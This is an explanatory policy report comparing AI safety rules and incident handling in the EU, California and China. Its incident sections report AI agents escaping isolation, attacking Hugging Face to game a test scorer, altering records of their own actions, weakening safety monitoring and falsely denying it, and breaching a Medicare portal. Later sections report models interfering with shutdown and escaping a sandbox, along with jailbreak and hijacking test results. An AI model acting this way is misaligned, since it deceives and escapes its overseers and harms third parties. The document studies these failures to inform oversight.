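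Meanwhile the administration has relied on agreements. An executive order in June set up a voluntary scheme in which companies give the government access to models before release. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check.

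A company can be penalized for breaking a legal duty even if it never agreed to the rule, but if it breaks a voluntary commitment, it has only broken its word. It can also withdraw from the commitment, as Anthropic did from its unilateral pledge to pause. The Accord still requires more on audits than SB 53 does, perhaps because companies will accept a stricter promise if they can later withdraw.

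The difference is smaller in practice than it sounds. A public promise can become evidence in a lawsuit, since American consumer law prohibits companies from deceiving the public. Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's assurances about its testing in much this way. The White House can also pressure a signatory by other means, and after the June export controls every developer knows that it might. But that pressure would be state direction and would depend on what officials wanted at the time.

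### One developer under both laws

Suppose an American company with annual revenue of $50 billion plans to train a model with 1.5 trillion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. Training the model would take 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations by the formula above, which is over both thresholds. The company has signed the EU's code and will sell the model in Europe and California.

| When | Owed in Brussels | Owed in Sacramento |
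| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold | A published safety framework, due since January 2026 for a company already covered |
| During development | A safety framework within four weeks of that notice, if it has none yet | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| At launch | A model report for the AI Office | A public report on the model, with a summary of the risk assessment |
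| After launch | A review of the framework at least once a year | A yearly review, and publication of any material change, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Largest fine | $1.5 billion | $1 million per violation |

The EU and California also both require reports of serious incidents. Much of the work overlaps, so the company could write one framework and adapt it for each. The maximum European fine equals 11 days of the company's revenue, while a single Californian fine equals about ten and a half minutes of it.

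Whether a fine deters a company also depends on how likely the fine is. If a company could earn an extra $100 million by skipping some tests and launching earlier, the threat of the full European fine would outweigh that gain once the company put its chance of being fined above about 7%. In California, a $1 million fine would not outweigh the gain even if it were certain, and the state would have to prove more than 100 violations before the total did. SB 53 must therefore work mainly through publicity and the risk that a false statement leads to a larger case under other laws. The EU can also take a model off the market, which could cost the company far more than the fine, but the Commission has never done so. A company may reasonably doubt that the Commission would remove a product that European businesses use every day.

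### Changed documents and changed models

The laws have led companies to publish some safety documents. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a new "Frontier Compliance Framework" written for that law. xAI provides stronger evidence of the laws' effect because it had missed its own deadline of May 2025 for a finished safety framework. It published one that August, soon after signing the safety chapter of the EU's code and in the same month that the EU's duties began. The timing suggests that the legal deadline prompted xAI to publish after its voluntary deadline had failed to, although xAI was also under public criticism for the delay.

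The law followed what most large developers were already doing. Leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, before SB 53 or the RAISE Act existed. CSIS finds that the state proposals that became law were modest ones that mirrored industry practice. Anthropic published its own model for such a law while legislators were debating theirs. Many of the companies that comply would have had a framework anyway, so their compliance is weak evidence of the law's effect.

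A law that requires a safety framework doesn't necessarily stop a company from weakening it. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The law requires a company to explain such a change publicly but doesn't forbid it. The EU's code gives the AI Office more grounds to object, since a signatory must show that its remaining risks are acceptable.

There is much less evidence that these duties have changed the models. OpenAI tightened its security in August 2026, the month the AI Office gained its powers, but the attack on Hugging Face a few weeks earlier is a better explanation. The Commission hasn't published the replies to its November questions, which may include more about what the companies changed and why.

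A fair comparison is also hard to find, because developers usually sell the same model everywhere, leaving no version unaffected by the law. Researchers could instead compare models trained with slightly more and slightly less than 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold. These models should be about equally capable, but the extra duties generally apply only to those above the threshold. If those models resisted jailbreaks clearly better, the law would be a plausible cause, though researchers would still have to account for differences in the companies' size and habits.

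### Cost, vagueness and expertise

Critics of these laws worry most about their economic cost. The Trump administration argues that a patchwork of state rules burdens American companies and slows them down in the race with China. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has not decided whether to regulate more strictly, partly because of what Europe could lose if other countries don't follow. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, replies that rules that support innovation build the trust innovation depends on.

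A rough calculation suggests that the cost objection is much stronger against the EU's rules than against SB 53. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. A compliance team of 50 people at $400,000 each would cost another $20 million a year. SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, which could afford this. The EU has no revenue test, and a training run at its threshold costs only about $14 million. A small developer could presumably manage with a smaller team, but some of the work, such as testing whether a model can help with biological weapons, is no smaller for a small company. Separate state laws add less work than the word "patchwork" suggests, because nearly all of them require the same framework, risk assessment and protections.

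The duties are also vague. The Commission published its report on responsibility for risk because companies could not be sure what that part of the code required. The report appeared on 28 October 2026, almost three months after the AI Office gained the power to punish mistakes. Defenders of broad wording can reply that a precise list of tests would soon be out of date and that guidance can fill the gaps, and the report does offer a detailed checklist. This is a fair defence of the code, but it does not justify issuing the guidance so late. Vague duties also favour large companies, which can afford lawyers to argue about what "acceptable" risk means.

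The AI Office has only about 40 people working on AI safety, out of a total staff that Agence Europe puts at 140. They have to check the work of companies with far more researchers and much better access to the models. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has said enforcement is "not on the level" he would like.

The European Commission has sought outside experts to supply expertise it lacks. In *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), it announced a panel of 60 independent specialists, which held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents in October. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser. Since 10 August, it has had detailed rules for bringing in outside experts and for the technical access that companies must give them, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Most of the panel's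 members work in academia, so they can advise on a case but are unlikely to spend months examining one company's systems. The office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic were well chosen, which suggests that it knows what to look for, but checking the answers will require access to the models and more people.

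## How failures are reported, investigated and corrected

The EU's AI Office questioned OpenAI about its agents only after the company the agents attacked had noticed the break-in. Correcting a failure usually requires someone to notice and report it, outsiders to find out what happened, and someone to pay for the damage or change the system. Anyone who controls one of these steps can block the later ones, and who controls them differs between China, the EU and the United States.

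### Duties to report

China's newest incident rules, in force since 1 November 2025, cover all cybersecurity incidents, whether or not they involve AI. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires incident reports "without undue delay" for general-purpose models with systemic risk, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Code of Practice adds deadlines. California's incident-reporting duty is part of SB 53.

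For the Chinese rules, the table draws on two law firms' summaries: Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) and Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* (2025). The other columns follow the code's text in *AI Act Documents* and the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

| | China | EU code | California |
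| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must report | Any network operator | Developer of a model with systemic risk | Developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations |
| What counts | Harm to networks or data that also affects the country, society or economy, such as a leak of over 1 million people's data | A model's involvement in disrupted infrastructure, a serious security breach, a death, or serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control, or tampering with or theft of weights, that injures or kills; some deception of the developer by a model |
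| Who is told | The provincial CAC office; for critical infrastructure, its supervising department and the police | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | The Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency |
| Deadline | 4 hours; 2 for central government bodies; 1 for critical infrastructure | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
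| Whether the public learns of it | No duty to publish | No duty to publish | Anonymised yearly summary only |

The two law firms disagree about China's reporting threshold. Morgan Lewis says that companies need to report only incidents at or above the second-lowest of four severity levels, such as those causing direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $740,000). Latham & Watkins reads the rules as covering even the lowest level. Under Latham's reading, officials would also hear about many small failures, which can give warning of larger ones.

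Differences in which incidents must be reported matter more than differences in deadlines. Suppose a teenager dies by suicide after a chatbot encouraged it. Under the EU's code, the developer would have to report the death within ten days of learning that its model was involved. In California it probably wouldn't have to report the death, because the law covers mass casualties, escaped models and stolen weights. The Chinese rules wouldn't apply either, because the incident didn't harm a network.

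Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains the EU's separate reporting duty for high-risk systems. That duty will have little practical effect until the postponed rules on those systems apply.

A developer usually has to decide for itself whether an event must be reported, so it can stop the process at the start. To make developers less afraid to report, the European Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and China can reduce penalties for companies that took precautions and reported on time. California relies more on punishment and can fine a developer that fails to report.

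After a company reports a failure, officials may not publish the report or require a correction. California exempts incident reports from public records requests. According to CalMatters (2025), the reports go to legislators and the governor instead, possibly with trade secrets removed. The first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change anything. The AI Office and the CAC do have such powers, but the public can't easily tell whether they use them.

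### The Hugging Face break-in

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit software flaws. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They looked for ways to cheat, and seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

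Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It had a strong commercial reason to look for the intruder. It tried to analyse the attack with American commercial frontier models, but the details of the hack triggered their safeguards. It instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, which it could run on its own computers. Hugging Face's head of machine learning said this helped to contain the attack quickly. But according to ChinaTalk, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel read the later reports and found no evidence that the model helped significantly while the attack was happening.

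The attack does not clearly meet California's definition of a reportable incident. It caused no known deaths and no known damage near the law's $1 billion threshold, so it could qualify only under the clause on models that deceive their developer to get around its monitoring. That clause also requires a materially increased risk of catastrophe. At least a fifth of the agents investigators studied showed interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in small ways. But their reasoning was about fooling an automated scorer, not people. OpenAI could therefore argue that the agents weren't deceiving the company, and California could reply that the records belonged to OpenAI.

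The EU's code fits much better because it explicitly names cyberattacks and sets a five-day deadline for them. The AI Act's research exemption is still an obstacle, but about 5% of the agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available by the time the investigators reported. For those agents, it is harder to argue that the failure concerned only an experimental model.

### METR's investigation

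OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the incident, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked at OpenAI for six days without payment from the company and published their findings on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is the source of most of the figures above.

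OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did and whether they tried to hide it. One of the seven, added by OpenAI, was whether the test itself had contributed to the bad behaviour. The researchers concluded that it had, because 30 to 40% of the tasks may have been impossible. They agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage, or the company's plans to prevent a repeat, and the investigation also didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

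Within those limits, the researchers had unusually good access. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 unredacted transcripts. OpenAI invited them back twice when the first data was incomplete. There was far too much to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the model lied to them but could not rule this out.

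They called the exercise an excellent precedent. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report instead criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation after setting such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes, and thought the law should require this for severe incidents.

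According to The Decoder, METR also wants investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned remedies would work. It acknowledges that this could take months.

A quick voluntary investigation is useful because the public learns the basic facts while they still matter. But a developer that chooses the questions can avoid asking whether it should have prevented the attack, which matters most for liability. A legal right to investigate would solve this only if the investigators also had enough technical skill and computing power. The six-day study alone used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's services.

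### Late disclosures and the Medicare breach

Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, most of them from May or June. Four days later, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News.

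In one of the breaches, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not learn of this until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The delay exposes a gap in all three sets of rules. None requires the developer to tell the victim, though other laws, such as those on data breaches, may. Without notice, a victim that hasn't spotted the intruder can't repair its systems or sue.

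California then sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The court can therefore consider the question that METR and Redwood had to leave out. It can also order OpenAI to hand over evidence, whereas the invited researchers could only request it.

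| Step | Who took it | Main pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery of the attack | Hugging Face | The threat to its own business |
| Outside investigation | METR and Redwood, with OpenAI's consent | OpenAI's reputation and concern about safety |
| Formal questions | The EU's AI Office | The AI Act |
| Published list of cases | OpenAI | Public and official scrutiny, with no known legal order |
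| Lawsuit | California's Attorney General | Consumer protection and nuisance law |

The press mostly spread what companies and victims had disclosed. It sometimes added accounts that the company involved disputes, such as the *Financial Times* report about OpenAI's catastrophic risk team. The voluntary disclosures were probably not purely voluntary, since by October OpenAI was answering questions from several governments.

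### How Chinese incidents become known

Chinese officials and experts paid close attention to the break-in. *Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of China's science ministry, covered it prominently in neutral, technical language. It also interviewed Huang Wenhong of a research institute under the industry ministry, who recommended treating every agent as a potential insider threat and using AI to detect attacks at machine speed. The CAC's warning about escaped models followed on 1 September.

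Other responses were more nationalistic. State-led accounts on Weibo, a social media site, promoted hashtags about OpenAI losing control and Hugging Face seeking help from a Chinese model. A state television commentary on 30 August accused the United States of calling cheaper and more open Chinese models "safety threats" to block competition. ChinaTalk cautions that the patriotic coverage may not reflect an order from Beijing, because nationalism also attracts readers.

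Zhou Hongyi, co-founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company Qihoo 360, wanted firm limits on what AI agents can do and more rigorous disclosure that separates confirmed facts from speculation. He rejected the idea that the main lesson was that Chinese models are superior.

Chinese commentators could discuss OpenAI's failure in such detail because OpenAI and the investigators had published long reports, with Chinese translations. Comparable accounts of a Chinese developer's own agents are hard to find. Failures in China usually become public in other ways:

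- Courts publish or describe disputes in which someone sued a provider.
- Regulators announce crackdowns, such as the one on unlabelled false information.
- CAICT publishes its mostly anonymous test results.
- Foreign researchers test models that they can download or use online.

These sources reveal faults in finished products much better than accidents inside companies. If a Chinese AI agent escaped during a test and caused no damage abroad, the developer could keep quiet. If the developer reported the escape, officials could keep the report confidential, and editors under political control would have little freedom to investigate. Local governments trying to meet adoption targets would also have reason to avoid publicity. An attack on a foreign company would be harder to hide, because the victim could announce it.

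Failures that are kept secret may still be corrected. The CAC may receive a report within four hours and order changes that the public never hears about, possibly faster than an American court would. Chinese developers may also have had fewer serious agent incidents, perhaps because they ran fewer highly capable agents. Outsiders can't distinguish these possibilities from a failure to report, so the lack of a Chinese equivalent to the Hugging Face case is very weak evidence of safer development.

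### Fault in the Chinese courts

On 7 September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued a 24-provision opinion on AI disputes to guide courts across the country in applying existing laws. As Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, the general rule is ordinary fault liability, so a person harmed by an AI system must normally show that the developer, provider or user was at fault. The judge considers the system's autonomy and transparency, the risks, the precautions taken, and how far each party could foresee and control the harm.

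A provider can also become liable if it fails to act promptly after receiving proper notice that its service is generating content that infringes someone's personal rights. Users who deliberately prompt a system to produce such content may be liable too. Newsgd's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* adds that victims can ask for an injunction when waiting would cause harm that is hard to repair.

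Earlier cases show how a fault rule works. In 2025 a chatbot gave a user the wrong address for a university campus, insisted it was right, and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The user sued, but the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026, according to the lawyer Ivy Liang. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) reports the opposite outcome in a case where false output had damaged someone's reputation. The Nanjing court held the provider responsible but did not impose strict liability, under which a provider pays even if it was careful.

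The Supreme People's Court chose fault-based liability partly to avoid discouraging innovation. Its president had praised the courts in March for respecting a "margin for error" in new technology, the South China Morning Post reported. According to the Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The Evolving Relationship Between the National People's Congress & the Supreme People's Court* (2026), the drafters consulted courts, government bodies, industry and selected experts, but not the general public. AI companies therefore had more opportunity to comment than most of the people AI might injure.

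A fault rule encourages precautions only if victims can prove carelessness. Suppose a product has a 10% chance of causing 10 million yuan of harm, and a precaution costing 500,000 yuan would prevent it. Under strict liability, the developer would take the precaution, because it would otherwise expect to pay 1 million yuan in damages. If victims had to prove fault and could do so only 30% of the time, the expected payment would fall to 300,000 yuan, less than the price of the precaution. The opinion addresses this problem in copyright cases, where a developer that denies infringement may have to produce its training records. A similar rule for injuries would make the fault standard much more effective.

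### Chatbot lawsuits in the United States

American courts also rely heavily on fault, under laws that vary by state. In March 2026, for example, a California jury found Meta negligent in designing Instagram and liable for harm to a young user. State attorneys general can also sue on the public's behalf, so cases don't depend entirely on victims who can afford to sue.

Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company also faces more than a dozen private suits. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections"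 and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

Unlike SB 53's incident reports, these suits bring individual injuries to public attention, and researchers elsewhere can study them. 辛艳艳 and colleagues (2026), at Fudan University in Shanghai, discuss American suits against Character.AI and OpenAI in a report on the governance of AI companions.

Character.AI, a companion service once valued at over $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October after facing lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December a buyer won the platform with a bid of just over $32 million, about 3% of its earlier valuation. Anyone with a claim against the company may have to compete with its other creditors for what is left.

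The lawsuits may have contributed to the bankruptcy, but the order of events doesn't prove it. The service is still running and, according to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), will continue under the new owner if the court approves. The accounts and data of users under 18 will not transfer. Forty-two attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats, so their pressure may have helped secure that protection. How safe the platform is for its remaining users will depend on the new owner.

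Liability can also discourage companies from disclosing failures, which is the first step in correcting them. A frank public account gives a company's opponents evidence, so its lawyers may advise it to publish less. The Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission only partly helps, because others can still sue.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can report what their company would rather keep private, if they are able to take the risk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

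The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. The Associated Press reports both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

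An outsider can't judge which account is right without seeing the messages to METR. A company needs rules about confidential information, and might give evaluators less access if it couldn't trust its staff to follow them. But if employees think they could lose their jobs for speaking frankly to an evaluator, the evaluator will learn less even when its formal access stays the same.

SB 53 would offer limited help in such a dispute. It protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power over them or power to investigate, but METR is none of these. The EU's code similarly protects disclosures to "competent authorities". Researchers who had also raised their concerns with a manager would have a better case. They would need to show that this contributed to their dismissal, and the company would then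 have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, so the main deterrent is the threat that the employee will sue. LawAI also notes that the law does not cover contractors, who often do safety testing. In China, individuals can report major cybersecurity incidents to a CAC hotline, so workers there also have a way to reach the government, though not the public.

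### Why more reports need not mean less safety

The number of incidents that the public hears about depends on three things:

published incidents = actual incidents × share noticed × share disclosed

Suppose one developer has 50 incidents, notices 80% of them and publishes half of those, so the public hears of 20. Another has 200 incidents, notices 20% and publishes a tenth of those, so the public hears of 4. The first developer looks five times worse, although it had only a quarter as many incidents.

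Charting the 19 cases on OpenAI's list by publication date would make its agents appear to have got worse in the autumn, although most of the misbehaviour happened in May or June. The company also expanded its monitoring in August, so it may now catch failures that it would previously have missed. Growth in use can also raise the number of incidents. If incidents double while agents do three times as much work, the rate per task falls by a third.

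A long list of disclosed failures still doesn't show that a company is safe. More capable agents can do more damage, and a company may disclose 19 cases and have others it hasn't found. A fair comparison would require similar monitoring at each company and the number of tasks its agents performed. Until developers publish those figures, the most comparable failures are those hardest to hide, such as vehicle crashes and attacks that victims discover themselves.

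## What safety tests of Chinese, American and European models show

Safety tests depend less on what developers choose to disclose, because a tester can give every model the same requests and count how often each one complies. The most detailed official comparisons come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the US Commerce Department that evaluates AI models.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2

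In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow planted instructions. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

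Those models are now more than a year old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives more mixed results for a newer Chinese model, which Zhipu (Z.ai) released with open weights in June 2026. In the table, an exploit is working code that takes advantage of a software flaw.

| Test | What CAISI did | Result for GLM-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive biology questions | Asked a private set of questions, with and without public jailbreaks | Answered more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models |
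| Openly malicious hacking requests | Sent 30 requests, then repeated them with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most of them both times |
| Building exploits as an agent | Set 10 tasks of up to 300 messages each | Never refused |
| Public hijacking attacks | Hid the most effective of 31 known attacks in emails, calendar events and documents | No attack succeeded |
| Hijacking attacks adapted to the model | Let an automated system keep searching for stronger attacks | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as closed American ones |

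The biology test measured whether a model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answer was correct. A detailed but useless answer therefore counted against a model as much as a dangerous one.

The two hacking results are compatible because the 30 requests stated a harmful purpose and the exploit tasks did not. CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2's safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with attacks when the request doesn't sound malicious. This fits the theory that Chinese developers optimise for the launch assessment, which uses plainly worded questions.

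GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well, although the assessment doesn't cover it. Commercial demand is a more likely reason than the assessment, because Zhipu promotes the model for long tasks and its customers would bear much of the loss from a hijacking. But any developer can find the 31 public attacks and train against them, so the adaptive test is more demanding. The American lead on the adaptive test is fairly tentative, because that test covered only one malicious task and one route into the agent.

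### Safeguards on one side only

CAISI tested the American models through cloud services with the providers' safeguards on, including filters for fields such as biology where the developer had set them up. It downloaded the Chinese models' weights and ran them on its own servers without adding any such safeguards. CAISI acknowledges that tests of Zhipu's or DeepSeek's own services might give different results.

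This is a fair test of what users can get from each product, because someone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets the version CAISI tested, while an ordinary OpenAI customer gets the filters too. But it is a poor way to tell whether Chinese developers train their models less carefully. Suppose two equally well-trained models each refuse 80% of dangerous questions, and one developer also runs a filter that stops 90% of the remaining answers. Users would get answers to 20% of dangerous questions from the model without the filter and 2% from the model with it.

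Filters can strongly affect whether a model refuses dangerous requests. Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, it gave the biosecurity group SecureBio several versions with different safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version with its biological filters off rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. Every version with the full safeguards refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request on the task.

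If CAISI had tested that early version the way it tested GLM-5.2, the American model would have looked very unsafe on this task. But this was one task and one unfinished model, and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, had not shown the same weakness with its filters off, so some of the American advantage probably comes from training.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) measured the effect of safeguards on a Chinese model. Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's answers lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Additional guardrails raised its scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology, the field where CAISI found GLM-5.2 weaker than the American models. Concordia tested a different company's model and used a different scale from CAISI, so its figures can't be used to correct CAISI's result, but they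 suggest that the missing safeguards account for a good part of it.

For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of three American models with the provider-side safeguards turned off, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. If it had also run the biology questions on those versions, the results would have helped show how much of the gap came from training.

### Gaps between companies in the same country

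CAISI tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 in the same way, without provider-side safeguards, and GLM-5.2 appeared more resistant than the other two to both jailbreaks and hijacking. All three developers are Chinese and face the same regulator. Concordia also found that DeepSeek's model was clearly more inclined to persuade people on harmful topics than the others it tested, which included GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3.

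American models differ just as widely. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the AI safety research group FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from each of four models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing, while the estimates for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were each under $300. All four models are closed, so the way they were released can't explain the difference.

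The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, shows similar gaps among models released in November 2026. The first two columns give the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds, and the last gives the share of ordinary tasks in which an agent cheated.

| Model | Help with chemical weapons | Help with biological weapons | Cheating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
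| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Repeated attempts can be likely to succeed eventually even when the success rate per attempt is low. If attempts are independent and each has a 2.9% chance of success, someone who makes 50 has a 77% chance of at least one success. If the developer notices and closes the account after five attempts, the chance falls to 14%. For closed models, monitoring can therefore matter as much as refusals.

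Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to break anonymous models. In its November contest, the hardest and easiest of the 24 models to break both came from American companies. Attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Even the stronger American products fail some tests. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that investigators could develop detailed plans for terrorist attacks with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok (Dille, 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*). The investigators tested only American products, so we can't use their result to rank countries, but it shows that closed release and provider-side safeguards don't guarantee safety.

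### Shutdown tests of DeepSeek's models

A model that refuses dangerous questions may still resist its user's control. Concordia tested whether DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 would rewrite the scripts intended to shut it down. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran a similar test on a later model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports Fangcun's results.

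| Tester | Model | Condition | Interfered with shutdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concordia AI | V4 Pro 0813 | Without additional guardrails | 40% |
| Concordia AI | V4 Pro 0813 | With guardrails | 12% |
| Fangcun AI | V4.1 Flash | Warned that shutdown was imminent | 39% |
| Fangcun AI | V4.1 Flash | Explicitly told to allow shutdown | 2% |

The 40% and 39% rates are close, but they come from different models and test designs. Fangcun used DeepSeek's public interface, so its 39% reflects any protections DeepSeek applied there. A provider's safeguards therefore don't necessarily lower the rate to the 12% that Concordia found.

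The fall from 39% to 2% suggests that the model was mainly acting to finish its task and had no fixed aim of staying on. Fangcun's researchers similarly write that "its drive to finish the job can still override caution". Such a model is less alarming than one that resists shutdown whatever it is told, but it still poses a risk if an operator forgets the instruction. Instructions also don't always work. In another test, the model stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, despite being told not to interfere with it.

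Concordia found that V4 Pro had only limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long periods. For now, the model's weaker capabilities limit the damage from its behaviour. CAISI (2026) put the version of V4 Pro it tested in April about eight months behind the frontier.

These rates cover one Chinese developer, so they can't show that Chinese models are harder to control than American ones. Containment has failed for models from both countries. According to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), the American company Frontier Security found that Kimi K3 had escaped from a British government sandbox, an isolated environment for cyber tests. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had been involved in similar breaches.

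### Honesty and trends by model family

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks models from 15 developers around the world. It calculates a risk index for each model, which rises with dangerous capability and falls with safe behaviour. In the year to the third quarter of 2025, two American model families, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, kept low indices for cyberattack, biology, chemistry and loss of control. The loss-of-control index for xAI's Grok, also American, rose sharply. Among Chinese families, the indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early in that period for cyberattack, biology and chemistry, then fell. The biology index for Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply.

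Open-weight and closed models had broadly similar safety scores except in biology, where open-weight models did notably worse. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so this gap also affects comparisons between countries.

Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety from loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold. Both can be true because risk also depends on a model's capability. If a new model complies with 10% of dangerous requests instead of 20%, but does three times as much harm when it complies, its expected harm is 50% higher. Concordia also launched a new version of the platform in July, so changes in method may explain part of the rise.

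Models across the industry did poorly on honesty in 2025. On MASK, an honesty test, only four of the models on Concordia's platform scored above 80 out of 100, and 30% scored below 50. A dishonest model might misreport what it can do or has done, which makes the other safety tests harder to trust.

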